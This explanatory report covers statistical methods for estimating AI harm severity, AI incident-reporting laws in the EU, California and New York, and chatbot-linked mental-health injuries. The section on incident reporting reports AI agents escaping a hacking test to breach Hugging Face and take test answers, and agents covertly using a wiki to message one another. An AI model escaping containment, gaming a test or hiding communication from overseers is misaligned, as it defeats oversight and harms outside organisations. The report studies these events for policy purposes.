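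The width of this range is always u. In the earlier police example, 30% of recorded crashes caused an injury and about 54% of all crashes were missing, so the true injury share could be anywhere from 14% to 68%. If injury crashes are at least as likely to be reported as damage-only crashes, the true share can't exceed the recorded one, and the range narrows to 14% to 30%. The evidence on police reporting strongly supports this assumption.

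News coverage gives much wider bounds. In the invented example at the start, the press covered about 11 of 1,000 incidents, and 44% of those were serious. Without further assumptions, the true share of serious incidents could be anywhere between 0.5% and 99.4%. Assuming that the press is at least as likely to cover serious incidents as milder ones lowers the upper limit to 44%. Both ranges contain the true share, which was 1%, but they are too wide to be of much use.

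*Quantifying Automation Risk in High-Automation AI Systems* (Srivastava and Sah, 2026) recommends bounds of this kind, which the economist Charles Manski developed, for studies that use AI incident databases. The paper proposes using them to test whether more automation leads to more harm, and leaves the calculation with real incidents to future work. That calculation will need a value for u from outside the databases.

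A narrower range is possible if the analyst can limit how much more likely serious incidents are to be recorded. If they are k times as likely as other incidents, the true share is:

s ÷ (s + k × (1 − s))

If the recorded share is 30%, a k between 1 and 3 gives a true share between 12.5% and 30%. The analyst can also calculate the k that a given true share would require. In the news example, the true share could be below 5% only if serious incidents were at least 15 times as likely as others to be covered. A ratio that large is plausible, given that Flemish television was about 75 times as likely to cover a crash if someone died at the scene.

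Bounds don't help if they include every answer that matters. Jang had this problem when checking whether crashes in which one vehicle turns across another's path make up a smaller share of crashes for driverless cars than for human drivers. The federal form doesn't identify these crashes, so Jang calculated an upper limit by counting every collision between vehicles in which either was making a left turn or a U-turn. In the main comparisons, the upper limit was 0.57 to 0.76 times the human share. But it rose to 1.24 times in the version with reweighted human crashes. Counting crashes with unclear or unknown movements as well pushed it above 1 in nearly all the other versions. The difference may still be real, but these bounds can't establish it.

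### Zero deaths in 50 million miles

Correcting for missing cases matters less when there are very few severe incidents, because chance is then the larger source of error. The police data that Teoh and colleagues used contain 4,895 fatal crash involvements in about 222 billion miles, or 0.022 per million miles. At that rate, Waymo's driverless cars would have had about 1.1 fatal crash involvements in the 50 million miles they covered in the study, but they had none.

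If fatal crashes occur independently at a constant rate, a fleet exactly as dangerous as human drivers would have had a probability of e^(−1.1), or about one third, of having none. Even a fleet with 2.7 times the human rate would have had a 5% chance of having none. The absence of deaths is therefore weak evidence that Waymo's cars have fewer fatal crashes than people do. To rule out the human rate at the usual 5% level, the cars would have to travel about 136 million miles without a fatal crash.

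Teoh and colleagues assumed that the federal file was missing no fatal crashes, because a fatal crash would have attracted a lot of media attention. The assumption is probably right, but it hardly affects the calculation. If the file missed 10% of fatal crashes, the expected number on file would fall from 1.1 to 1.0, and the probability of seeing none would rise from 33% to 37%.

Waymo's record on serious injuries is much stronger evidence, because its cars had three crashes involving serious injury or worse, compared with about 58 expected from the human benchmark. A count of three is compatible with a true average between about 0.6 and 8.8, which would make Waymo's rate 85% to 99% lower than the human rate if the benchmark is exact. If a tenth of such crashes were missing, the corrected count would be 3.3, a much smaller change than chance could produce.

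## What mandatory incident reports will show about general-purpose AI

The corrections for missing crashes all start from reports that companies had to file. General-purpose AI, such as the models behind chatbots, has had no such reports. The European Union, California and New York have now passed laws that require some AI companies to report incidents. These laws had produced no public case files by early December 2026, but their wording already shows a good deal about what the files will contain. The files will probably help regulators investigate disasters, but they won't show how often AI injures people.

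### Who has to report what

| Rule | Who reports | What they report | To whom | Deadline |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act, Article 73 | Suppliers of high-risk AI systems | Death; serious harm to health, property or the environment; serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure; breaches of EU law on fundamental rights | Authority of the country where it happened, or the EU's AI Office | 15 days after learning of it; 10 for a death; 2 for infrastructure or a widespread infringement |
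| EU AI Act, Article 55 | Developers of general-purpose models with "systemic risk" | Serious incidents | AI Office | "Without undue delay" |
| California, SB 53 | Developers of frontier models | Critical safety incidents | Office of Emergency Services | 15 days after discovery; sooner if death or injury is imminent |
| New York, RAISE Act | Developers of frontier models | Critical safety incidents | New office in the Department of Financial Services | 72 hours after determining that one occurred |

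The wording of Article 73 comes from Osborne Clarke's *Amendments made to the AI Act by the Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), a marked-up text of the Act. High-risk systems are those with particular uses, such as sorting job applications or controlling a water supply. An ordinary chatbot isn't high-risk just because people ask it about their health.

The European Commission's AI Office supervises general-purpose models. According to Orrick's *EU AI Act Update* (2026), it also receives most Article 73 reports when the same company made the high-risk system and the model inside it, or when the system is part of a very large online platform.

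Article 55 covers only the most capable models and doesn't say how many days companies have to report an incident. A voluntary code of practice sets deadlines for companies that sign it. They have five days to report cybersecurity breaches and fifteen to report serious harm to health, rights, property or the environment, according to TNW's *OpenAI has filed an EU incident report on the hijacked German wiki*.

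Frontier models are those trained with very large amounts of computing power. California and New York define a "critical safety incident" identically, as does Illinois in its SB 315, according to Arnold and Llerena (2026), in *When Reporting an AI Security Incident Is Not Mandatory*. There are four kinds:

- Someone gains unauthorized access to a model's weights, the numbers that make up the trained model, and this leads to death or bodily injury.
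- A catastrophic risk materializes and causes harm. "Catastrophic" means more than 50 people killed or seriously injured, or more than $1 billion in damage.
- The developer loses control of a model, and this causes death or bodily injury.
- A model deceives its developer to get around controls or monitoring, outside a test designed to provoke this, in a way that shows a materially higher catastrophic risk.

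### Start dates and the first reports

It is unclear whether Article 73 is in force. The European Commission's *Commission issues draft guidance and reporting template* gave August 2026 as the start. In July 2026, the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* postponed the main high-risk rules to December 2, 2027 for listed uses such as hiring, and to August 2, 2028 for AI in regulated products. But the postponement mentions only parts of Chapter III of the Act, and Article 73 is in Chapter IX. Digital Policy Alert's *Performance monitoring requirement for high-risk AI systems in Digital Omnibus on AI* therefore treats incident reporting as applicable since August 2026 for AI in some regulated products. Applying Article 73 now may make little practical difference, because the rules that define a high-risk system are among those postponed.

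A high-risk system that was on the market before the new dates is exempt unless its design changes significantly afterward, though suppliers to public authorities must comply by August 2030. A private company's hiring software from 2025 could therefore harm people for years without anyone having to report it. As companies replace such systems, the number of reports will rise even if the amount of harm doesn't.

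The AI Office has been able to enforce the duty on general-purpose models since August 2, 2026, and sent its first formal requests for information on August 24, according to Mätzler, in *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*. Fines can reach 3% of worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. In November the Commission asked OpenAI and Anthropic how many safety incidents they had had and where the EU was affected, according to Uuk (2026), in *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115*. The reports the Commission already held evidently didn't answer either question.

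California's law took effect in January 2026, but outsiders can't request the incident reports under the state's public records law. The Office of Emergency Services must publish an anonymized summary each year. The State of California's *Report Section 22757.13 of the Business and Professions Code* lists the first summary as due on January 1, 2027, and shows none filed. New York's duties begin on the same day, under amendments the governor signed in March 2026, according to *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models* (2026).

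### What the thresholds do to a severity share

In the invented example of 1,000 incidents, only 10 caused a serious injury. If companies had to report only incidents that caused at least a serious injury, they would report at most those 10, and 100% of the reported incidents would be serious. That share would still be 100% if there had been 100,000 milder incidents, and no weighting could correct it.

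Such a file could still give a rate of serious harm, if someone knew how much people had used the systems. It could also give the share of serious injuries that were fatal, though this share would probably be too high. Suppose 2 of 10 serious injuries were fatal, and companies reported both deaths but only half of the other injuries. Deaths would make up 33% of the file instead of 20%.

A further problem is that Article 73 groups deaths with breaches of fundamental rights, for which it sets no minimum level of harm. Suppose the reports cover 5 deaths, 15 serious injuries and 80 cases of unlawful discrimination, so that deaths make up 5%. If an equality regulator then uncovers 100 more unlawful rejections by hiring software, the share of deaths falls to 2.5%, even though the number of deaths hasn't changed. Analysts should therefore count rights breaches separately.

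Article 73 reports will leave out many physical injuries, which will be recorded elsewhere or not at all. Makers of AI medical devices report only rights breaches under Article 73, because EU medical-device law has its own rules for deaths and injuries. Article 73 doesn't apply to cars, which the Act leaves to vehicle legislation. The reports will therefore contain little about medicine and road traffic, two of the areas where injuries are easiest to count.

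A supplier must also have established a causal link between its system and the harm, or a reasonable likelihood of one. The link is obvious if software at a water plant adds too much chlorine and people fall ill that afternoon. But if a benefits system wrongly stops a man's payments and his health declines over the following year, the supplier may never connect the two. Slow and indirect harms are therefore more likely to be missing from the reports, even when they are just as serious. Mengesha and colleagues object more broadly that the Act's definition excludes many harms most people would call serious.

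In California and New York, whether an incident must be reported often depends on how the harm happened rather than how severe it was. A bruise is reportable if it results from loss of control of a model, because "bodily injury" has no minimum. But if a man used a model's advice to kill 40 people, the developer could argue that it had nothing to report, because nobody stole the model, the model did what he asked, and the toll was below the catastrophic threshold. The same argument would exclude most injuries linked to chatbots. If California's first summary shows no deaths, that will not be evidence that AI caused none.

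### An escape from a test

In July 2026, OpenAI was testing how well its AI agents could hack. The agents broke out of their isolated test environment through a previously unknown software flaw and reached the internet. They then broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models and datasets, to get the answers to the test. The OECD's *OpenAI AI Models Escape Testing Environment, Breach Hugging Face and Other Platforms* (2026) adds that they breached four other platforms.

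Arnold and Llerena doubt that state law required a report. Nobody was physically hurt, so only the category for deception could apply. The agents got around their restrictions, but it isn't clear that they hid this from OpenAI. It is also unclear whether the event showed a materially higher risk of catastrophe, which Arnold and Llerena consider the hardest condition to meet. They point out that a regulator would often need the details of an incident to decide whether it meets these conditions, but the report is supposed to provide those details.

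OpenAI did tell the EU's AI Office about the incident. Bastians and Herbosch conclude in *The EU AI Act Mandates AI Incident Reporting* (2026) that this event was reportable under the Act but that future ones may not be. One difficulty is that the Act doesn't apply to testing before a model goes on the market, and OpenAI said the model chiefly responsible was an internal one it had never released. Euronews reported in *EU’s AI rules face first enforcement test over lab incidents* (2026) that by October the EU was investigating OpenAI and Anthropic over agents that had hacked outside organizations. It was still unclear whether the Act covers models that escape from testing.

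Arnold and Llerena expect companies to use their most capable models internally before anyone else has access, sometimes with fewer safeguards. If EU reporting rules don't cover this internal use, the reports will omit some incidents from the models most likely to cause them.

### Keeping injury and danger apart

The EU has also received a report about an event with no known victims. OpenAI's agents took over a dormant German-language wiki for two months in 2026, made about 18,000 posts, and used it to pass messages to one another. Nothing was stolen, and nobody has shown any measurable harm. In September the European Commission confirmed that OpenAI had filed a report but wouldn't say when it was filed.

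A model deceiving its developer without hurting anyone is worth a regulator's attention, but like the near misses in news databases, it doesn't belong in a count of injuries. California's summary may not let analysts separate such cases from injuries. If it reported 12 critical safety incidents without listing them by kind, they could all be deaths or all be deceptions that hurt nobody.

California also requires large developers to submit summaries, normally every three months, of their assessments of catastrophic risk from using their models internally. These summaries contain judgments about what might happen, so they shouldn't be counted as incidents.

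The OECD makes a similar distinction between incidents, in which an AI system caused harm, and hazards, in which it could have. Its monitor classed the Hugging Face breach as an incident because the break-in was a direct harm. An event can therefore be an incident for the OECD and reportable in the EU, but possibly not in California.

The OECD's common reporting framework, published in 2025, is meant to make such records compatible. It gives governments 29 criteria for describing an incident, including the kind of harm and who suffered it. In its draft guidance on Article 73, the European Commission (2025) seeks to align with the framework "wherever possible". If regulators recorded the same details in the same way, analysts could match cases between countries and remove duplicates. But countries could still set different thresholds for which incidents must be reported, and that alone could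 make their severity shares differ.

### How the AI rules compare with roads

Automated driving has seven advantages that make its severity estimates possible, and the AI rules supply few of them.

| | Roads | EU rules | California and New York |
|---|---|---|---|
| Physical event with a time and place | Yes | Sometimes; a rights breach may have no single time or place | A date, but no place |
| Telemetry | Good for automated cars, patchy for Level 2 | Suppliers of high-risk systems must collect performance data | No requirement in the reporting rules |
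| Named operator | Yes, in public | Regulators know it | Regulators know it; California's summary will hide it |
| Exposure data | Not in the crash files, but Waymo publishes its mileage | No requirement in the reporting rules | No requirement in the reporting rules |
| Injury scale | KABCO and the federal levels | Only a threshold of "serious harm" | Only "bodily injury" and the catastrophic threshold |
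| Human comparison | Police files | None | None |
| Public case files | Monthly | No duty to publish | Yearly reports |

The worst gap in the reports is probably the lack of data on exposure, meaning how much people use each system. Suppose two chatbots each have five serious incidents in a year, but one has 10 million users and the other has 500 million. The rates are 0.5 and 0.01 incidents per million users, a fiftyfold difference that no one could calculate from the reports alone.

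Because California's summary is anonymized, an analyst couldn't tell which incidents involved a particular developer's models, even if that developer published its user numbers. CalMatters (2025) also raised the concern that anonymity would make it hard to tell which models pose a threat. At best, an analyst could calculate a single incident rate for all frontier models together, and only if every large developer published comparable user numbers.

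Even the full reports will be short. According to IRMI, a report in New York must include the date, the reasons the incident qualifies, a brief description, and whether the developer was using the model internally. It need not include how many people were hurt or how badly, although the description would probably mention any deaths.

Mengesha and colleagues rank evidence on AI harm in tiers, with crash filings in the top tier, where an analyst can read the harm directly from an authoritative source. That ranking is too favorable, given how much correction crash filings need. Mandatory AI incident reports seem to fit better in the second tier, where an analyst combines several partial sources. An analyst could use them to set a lower limit on certain kinds of serious harm.

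### Why developers may not hear about harm

A robotaxi company owns the car, operates it and has its sensor data. A model developer often sells other companies access to its model, and they build products for their own customers. If one of those products gives a woman dangerous advice about her medicine, she may fall ill at home two days later and go to the hospital. The developer may have the text of the conversation, but that text won't include what happened to her afterward. If she complains, it will probably be to the company whose name is on the product.

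The developer is then much like the maker of a Level 2 car, which may learn of a crash only if someone reports it to the company. If people can download the model and run it on their own computers, the developer knows even less, because it may not have the conversation either. The agreement behind New York's law lets the original developer's report describe the limits of what it knows when an unaffiliated company has modified the model, according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *New York Enacts RAISE Act for AI Transparency Amid Federal Preemption Debate* (2025).

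Having the data doesn't guarantee that anyone will notice a problem. Outside researchers discovered OpenAI's agents on the German wiki, although the agents were running on the company's own models and had been posting for two months.

The EU's high-risk rules are stronger than the Standing General Order in one respect. They require suppliers to actively collect data on how their systems perform throughout their lifetime, including from the companies that use them, whereas a carmaker doesn't have to look for crashes. The code of practice calls for similar monitoring by developers of general-purpose models. But Mengesha and colleagues point out that neither document specifies how to analyze the data, so one company may find many more incidents than another.

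Deadlines also depend on what the company knows. New York's 72-hour clock starts only when the developer has determined that a critical safety incident occurred, according to *Governor Hochul Signs Cutting-Edge AI Legislation* (Berman and Oberfield, 2025). If a developer learns of an injury on March 1 and decides on June 1 that it qualifies, a report on June 4 would be on time. Under Article 73, the 15 days run from when the supplier becomes aware of the incident, so a report on the same injury would probably be due by March 16. An analyst who compares reporting delays should therefore measure them from the date of the incident.

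California and New York also accept reports from the public, which could reveal incidents that developers miss. In principle, either state could apply capture-recapture to the developers' reports and the public's, but outsiders won't be able to do this from an anonymized total.

### When people mistake compliance data for an evaluation

People will be tempted to use these reports to rank companies. If the AI Office received 30 reports from one developer and 3 from another, the first would look ten times as dangerous. Lin and colleagues, in their September 2026 paper, describe several ways in which such a conclusion can go wrong. They take their examples from driving, but each has a counterpart here:

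- The reports may measure something else. A developer with 30 cases of deception in tests may have injured nobody.
- The developer with 30 reports may have far more users.
- People may use the two models for different things, such as writing software and discussing their health.
- The developer with more reports may simply have better monitoring.
- The companies hold most of the evidence and have an interest in how it looks.

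Lin and colleagues propose an "evaluation contract", a written statement of a comparison's claim and the data that would support it. The analyst starts from the claim rather than from whatever data exist. They also want companies and regulators to decide what to record before a system goes into use, because some information is impossible to recover later. For example, if nobody recorded how many people asked a chatbot about medicine doses in 2026, companies could not recover that number to comply with a reporting law passed in 2028.

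They don't want to exclude companies from evaluating their own systems, since often only the company has the necessary data, as with Waymo's mileage. They prefer openness about methods, independent replication and controlled access for outsiders.

The paper contains no new estimates, and Lin and colleagues acknowledge that how well the idea transfers beyond driving still needs testing. Their warning applies most strongly to rankings and much less to using verified reports as a lower limit on deaths.

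### Whether to lower the thresholds

Arnold and Llerena argue that a government would learn little from a law covering only mass casualties and similar disasters, because it would hear about most of those anyway. They want developers to report model theft and loss of control even if nobody is hurt, along with unexpected behavior, signs of advanced capabilities in areas such as biology and hacking, and security failures. Lower thresholds would also make it easier to estimate what share of incidents are severe.

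The main objection is the burden on companies. According to Davis Wright Tremaine's *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers* (2026), Governor Kathy Hochul complained that New York's original bill would "impose broad compliance obligations on large-scale models without adequate specificity". The EU justified its postponement partly by saying that compliance had been more burdensome than expected, because technical standards and national authorities weren't ready.

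Too many trivial reports could also hide the important ones. Suppose a chatbot service handles a billion conversations a week, and one in 100,000 causes some minor harm. That would produce 10,000 reports a week. If one official can read 50 a day, the regulator would need 40 people for this service alone. NHTSA dropped some minor bumps from its crash files for a similar reason.

More reports would also not necessarily mean less bias. Deaths usually get noticed anyway, but a company finds mild harms only if it looks for them. A low reporting threshold could therefore make the most careful company appear to have the most incidents. Arnold and Llerena also warn that if a duty to report arises only when a company assesses its risks, the company has a reason to assess them less thoroughly. They suggest setting minimum standards for the assessments.

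They also suggest ways to reduce the work of reporting. A company could send a short notice first and the details after it has dealt with the problem. It could report less urgent events periodically, and governments could let it combine and anonymize them. The Standing General Order already does some of this, with separate five-day and monthly reports.

The best compromise for estimating severity is probably to have companies report every serious injury in full and regularly submit counts of milder injuries, along with the number of users. Totals alone would be hard to trust, because nobody could check them for duplicates or reassess the severity of the injuries. But the regulator could check a random sample rather than read every case. If a company counted 10,000 mild injuries, reviewing 400 of them would be enough to estimate the share classified correctly to within about five percentage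 points.

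## Estimating injuries linked to chatbots

The new reporting laws will probably leave out most injuries linked to chatbots, such as self-harm and delusions, so analysts need other sources. Lawsuits and news stories document a small number of deaths. At the other extreme, OpenAI's figures imply that more than a million people a week show signs of suicidal planning in their chats. There is very little information on the injuries in between, such as suicide attempts and hospital admissions, and no source shows how many of these people would have come to harm without a chatbot.

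### Who gets into the records

| Record | How a case gets in | Cases likely to be missing |
|---|---|---|
| Lawsuits | A victim or relative has the chats and finds a lawyer | Milder injuries; families who never saw the chats |
| News stories | Someone agrees to speak publicly | Ordinary or embarrassing cases |
| Complaints to regulators | Someone blames the chatbot and knows where to complain | People who don't connect the harm to the chatbot |
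| Clinical case reports | A doctor learns about the chats and writes up the case | Patients whom nobody asked |
| Company estimates | Software flags a conversation | Anything that happened after the chat |

In August 2025 a California family sued OpenAI, alleging that ChatGPT had encouraged their 16-year-old son, Adam Raine, to take his own life, according to ABC7 News' *Over 1 million people talk to ChatGPT about suicide weekly*. Many more suits have followed. *Another Week of Lawsuits Piling Up at OpenAI* (Bernard and Hendrix, 2026) describes eight complaints by state attorneys general and five by private plaintiffs, all from one week in October. The states' complaints share long identical passages, so counting them as eight incidents would be a mistake. That same week, Tech Justice Law (2026) announced three suits over a 15-year-old's death and other people's mental health harms. In another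 case, covered in Hindustan Times' *From murders to suicides* (2026), a man alleges that ChatGPT helped his wife plan to kill him.

Lawyers and journalists have more reason to take up a death than a milder harm such as a month of lost sleep. *Mass Media Narratives of Psychiatric Adverse Events Associated With Generative AI Chatbots* found that suicidal thoughts and behavior were the most common outcomes in the press accounts it reviewed. Many of the best-known cases also involve teenagers, but this may reflect which cases the media select more than who gets hurt. Only 13 of the 185 reports of harm that a support group collected were about people under 18, and the median age was 35.

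Trout, Koyejo and colleagues (2026), in *Underwriting the Agent Economy*, write that the worst AI incidents appear to be getting more severe, from invented refund policies in 2022 to wrongful-death cases in 2025. They may be right, but the worst case on record also tends to get worse as the number of users grows, even if each user's risk stays the same.

Several US states subpoenaed OpenAI over user safety in June 2026, according to the Associated Press article *OpenAI hit with multistate probe into possible user harm* (2026). There seems to be no published count of complaints to regulators about chatbot injuries.

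Doctors may learn about a patient's chatbot conversations only by chance. *Digital Echo Chambers* (Aquilina, 2026) describes a 13-year-old girl who arrived at a London emergency department with delusions and hallucinations. Her parents had confiscated her phone and found thousands of messages, including replies from a chatbot suggesting that she had supernatural powers. She also had a fever and hadn't been sleeping, so the chatbot was not the only possible cause. In another case, reported in *Substance-induced manic psychosis in which delusions were corroborated by a chatbot*, clinicians considered the chatbot one of several factors, but not the main one.

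### What OpenAI's percentages mean

The best-known company figures come from OpenAI's *Strengthening ChatGPT’s responses in sensitive conversations* (October 2025). They give the share of users in a given week whose conversations or messages contain certain signs.

| Sign | Share of weekly users | At 800 million users | At 1.2 billion users |
|---|---|---|---|
| Possible psychosis or mania | 0.07% | 560,000 | 840,000 |
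| Explicit signs of potential suicidal planning or intent | 0.15% | 1.2 million | 1.8 million |
| Potentially heightened emotional attachment to ChatGPT | 0.15% | 1.2 million | 1.8 million |

ChatGPT had 800 million weekly users when OpenAI published the percentages. The last column applies the same percentages to the 1.2 billion weekly users that OpenAI reported in its *DevDay 2026 Recap* in September 2026. The percentages have probably changed after a year of new models and new users, and the 1.2 billion may include people who use only OpenAI's other products.

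OpenAI doesn't appear to have published newer crisis percentages. Its October 2026 figures on teenagers measure how long they use ChatGPT. Teenagers average under 15 minutes a day, and fewer than 2% use it for more than three hours straight, according to Geo News' *OpenAI says teens use ChatGPT for under 15 minutes a day* (2026). These figures help in estimating exposure, but an average is of little use for understanding the heaviest users, who may be the ones most at risk.

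One person can show several signs, so adding the rows of the table would count some people more than once. Adding up weekly figures could overcount even more, because the same people may show signs in many weeks. The yearly share of users showing signs of suicidal planning would be 0.15% if they were the same people every week and 7.8% if they were different people each week. With a steady 1.2 billion users, that is between 1.8 million and 94 million people.

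These figures measure distress in conversations, not injury. Someone who describes a suicide plan to ChatGPT may call a helpline that evening or attempt suicide a month later, and the chat may not show which. The conversation may also have helped. *AI Companions as Hyper Attachment and Caregiving Targets* (2026) cites a survey of 1,006 students who used the companion chatbot Replika, 30 of whom volunteered that it had stopped their suicidal thoughts.

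*Generative Artificial Intelligence Use and Adolescent Mental Health* cites a survey of 3,466 US adolescents in which 14.7% said a chatbot had encouraged them to harm themselves. This figure isn't comparable to OpenAI's 0.15%, because the survey asked teenagers what chatbots had told them, while OpenAI looked for signs of what users were planning. Neither figure measures how many people hurt themselves.

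### Better detection raises the count

OpenAI acknowledges that it has to accept some false alarms to catch a useful share of the real cases. Suppose 1,000 of a million users are in crisis, and the software flags 80% of them and 0.1% of everyone else. It would flag 800 people correctly and 999 wrongly, so the company would report 0.18% when the true share is 0.10%. OpenAI doesn't give either error rate in its post, so outsiders can't tell whether 0.15% is too high or too low.

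Suppose an earlier version of the software caught only 40% of the users in crisis, with the same false alarms, and so flagged 1,399 people. Upgrading it to catch 80% raises that count by 29%, although the number of people in crisis hasn't changed. A change that only reduced false alarms would lower the count.

OpenAI's investigators once looked for fraud, foreign influence operations and child exploitation, but not for self-harm or psychological distress, according to Khaleej Times' *What OpenAI Did when ChatGPT users lost touch with reality*. A count of the distress cases they found at that time would have been close to zero. OpenAI has since worked on recognizing risks that become clear only over many messages, which should reveal cases that a check of single messages would miss.

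Counts of the company's responses to conversations have a similar problem. Pulitzer Center's *Inside the OpenAI Team Reading the Darkest Chats Too Late To Help* describes a tiny group of reviewers who can't keep up, so the number of chats they review depends on staffing. Alerts to parents are no better as a measure. In tests for the Youth AI Safety Institute's *ChatGPT for Teens Risk Assessment*, testers explicitly discussed suicidal thoughts, self-harm or disordered eating on more than a dozen new accounts linked to a parent's and received no alerts.

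OpenAI warns that future measurements may not be comparable with past ones. It could largely solve this by running each new version of its detection software on a sample of old conversations. Suppose the old version flagged 0.15% of users last year and the new version flags 0.20% this year. If the new version also flags 0.20% of last year's users, the increase is due to the change in software.

### The injuries in between

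The support group's reports are the closest thing to a record of serious but nonfatal injuries. The Human Line Project collected them through its website between August 2025 and February 2026 from people who believed a chatbot had harmed them or someone close to them. In *Delusions and Harms Associated With AI Chatbot Use*, Morrin, Soundararajan and colleagues (2026) had pairs of clinically experienced raters code each report.

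| Outcome mentioned | Affected people (95 reports) | Relatives, friends and others (90 reports) | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Suicidal thoughts | 7 | 4 | 11 |
| Suicide attempt | 2 | 1 | 3 |
| Hospital admission | 19 | 20 | 39 |
| Death by suicide | Not applicable | 4 | 4 |

The reports include more deaths than suicide attempts. Attempts are far more common than deaths in the general population, so this almost certainly reflects who reported and which outcomes the form listed. The form for relatives had boxes for deaths and hospitalization but none for suicide attempts. Morrin and colleagues warn against assuming that an outcome didn't happen because a report doesn't mention it. They also say the reports can't show how common these injuries are or whether chatbots caused them.

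Even clinicians found the reports hard to code. In 71% of reports, the raters initially agreed on whether someone had delusions (kappa 0.52). In 93.5%, they agreed on whether there was harm to others, but few reports mentioned such harm, and kappa was only 0.27.

Researchers can use hospital records to find cases without people having to come forward. Aarhus University's *New research* describes a Danish study that searched the psychiatric records of nearly 54,000 patients for words such as "chatbot" and "ChatGPT". For 38 patients, or 0.07%, the notes suggested that chatbot use had made their illness worse, most often by reinforcing delusions. OpenAI's figure for possible psychosis or mania is also 0.07%, but the match is a coincidence, since the Danish figure covers psychiatric patients over almost three years and includes only cases that someone wrote down.

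Staff didn't routinely ask about chatbots, and only 126 patients' notes mentioned them. The 38 are 30% of those patients, but that share isn't the risk for a patient who uses a chatbot, because staff are more likely to note use that worries them. Søren Dinesen Østergaard, who led the research, attributes part of the rise in notes that mention chatbots to greater awareness among staff. He calls the 38 cases the tip of the iceberg, and many cases are probably missing, but the study doesn't establish that chatbots caused the ones it found.

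The OECD's news monitor recorded this study as a single incident, *AI Chatbots Linked to Worsening Mental Health Symptoms in Vulnerable Patients* (2026). The entry states that chatbot use "directly led" to worse mental health and suicides, although the researchers had stressed that they hadn't shown a direct causal link. An analyst who relied on the entry would misjudge both the number of cases and the strength of the evidence.

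### People who would have been hurt anyway

A survey cited in *Characterizing Delusional Spirals through Human-LLM Chat Logs* (2026) found that about 24% of US adults have used chatbots for mental health. *Use of Generic Large Language Model Chatbots for Mental Health Issues* reports estimates of roughly 25% to 50% from other samples. *Seeking Late Night Life Lines* (2025) points out that people in crisis have particular reasons to use chatbots, which are anonymous and available at any hour. So even if chatbots had no effect on suicide, perhaps a quarter or more of the Americans who died by suicide would have used one for mental health. Finding such chats on a dead person's phone is therefore weak evidence that the chatbot caused the death, unless the content of the chats provides stronger evidence.

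To judge whether chatbots cause a harm, an analyst needs the background rate, which is how often that harm would happen without them. Suppose 10 in 100,000 ChatGPT users would die by suicide each year even without chatbots. Among 1.2 billion users, that is 120,000 deaths a year. If chatbots raised or lowered the rate by 1%, there would be 1,200 more or fewer deaths a year, but the press might report 20 deaths in either case.

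Dividing those 20 deaths by 1.2 billion users gives one reported death per 60 million users. The risk of a user dying by suicide is much higher, at one in 10,000 in the example. The figure could understate the risk that a chatbot causes a death, because most such deaths might never reach the news. It could also overstate that risk, because some or all of the 20 people might have died anyway, so it isn't a reliable lower bound. A press count of robotaxi deaths is easier to use as a lower bound, since investigators can usually establish whether the car hit someone.

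In lawsuits over suicides, the two sides can read the same chats differently. OpenAI argues that the Raine complaint quoted selected portions of the chats that need more context, and in its response to the court it raises Adam Raine's mental health and life circumstances. The company and the family each have an interest in their own reading. A history of mental illness doesn't rule out that a chatbot made things worse.

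### Studies with a comparison group

Randomized trials account for the background rate directly, because researchers randomly assign who uses the chatbot. In *AI Deactivation Reduces Loneliness and Increases Social Interaction* (2026), 306 people gave up AI for 14 days and 319 for one day. Loneliness fell more in the 14-day group (p = 0.028). This is moderate evidence at best, because loneliness was one of three main outcomes, which makes a chance finding more likely, and people knew which group they were in.

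A 21-day trial with 183 people, summarized in *AI Companions as Hyper Attachment and Caregiving Targets*, found no overall effect on loneliness or relationships from chatting daily with an AI companion, compared with playing word games. This doesn't necessarily conflict with the trial in which people gave up all AI, since that is a different change from starting to chat with a companion.

Larger studies compare people by how much they choose to use AI. *Generative AI Use and Depressive Symptoms Among US Adults* surveyed 20,847 people and found that daily users had 30% greater odds of at least moderate depression. AI use could contribute to depression, or depression could lead people to use AI more, and a single survey can't distinguish between these explanations.

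*Living with AI Companions* (2026) followed users of Character.AI, a companion service, for about a year and found that sustained companionship predicted lower well-being. Following people over time is better than surveying them once, but only 439 of the 1,182 participants answered the second survey. The researchers corrected for this statistically, but the study would still understate the harm if the people who fared worst were the least likely to answer and the correction didn't fully capture that.

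None of these studies can settle whether chatbots cause suicides, because suicides are too rare. At the background rate assumed above, a trial would need to follow roughly 235,000 people in each group for a year to have an 80% chance of detecting even a doubling of the suicide rate. Hospital admissions and suicide attempts are more common, so they would be better outcomes to measure in a large study.

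### Asking the same questions of everyone

An October 2025 article in Psychiatric Times (2025) said its authors knew of no systematic monitoring of chatbot harms. Emergency departments could start by asking patients which chatbots they use, how often and for what, and whether this affects their work or relationships. The report on the patient with substance-induced psychosis suggests similar questions, and *The AWARE Framework for Assessing Patients’ Use of AI* gives clinicians a structure for asking about AI use, the reasons for it, attachment, risk and effects on daily life.

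To estimate causation, staff would have to ask every patient about chatbot use, including one who came in with a broken wrist. If they asked only people with delusions or suicidal thoughts, they would have no comparison group. *The Parallel Consultation* notes that patients may admit to using a chatbot but not reveal what they told it. Some questions would therefore require chat logs, obtained with the patient's consent.

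Death investigations could also reveal chatbot use that interviews with family and friends might miss. Sophie Rottenberg, who was 29, confided her suicidal thoughts to ChatGPT but not to her therapist, parents or best friend, according to NPR's *She told no one about her agony except ChatGPT* (2026). Investigators would have to check for chatbot use in every suicide and record whether they found any, found none or couldn't get access.

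Suppose a study found that 40% of people who died by suicide had used a chatbot for emotional support in their last month, compared with 25% of living people of the same age and sex. The odds of chatbot use would be twice as high among those who died. But if 40% of equally distressed living people had also used one, the odds would be the same in both groups, and the data would not be evidence that chatbots had made suicide more likely.
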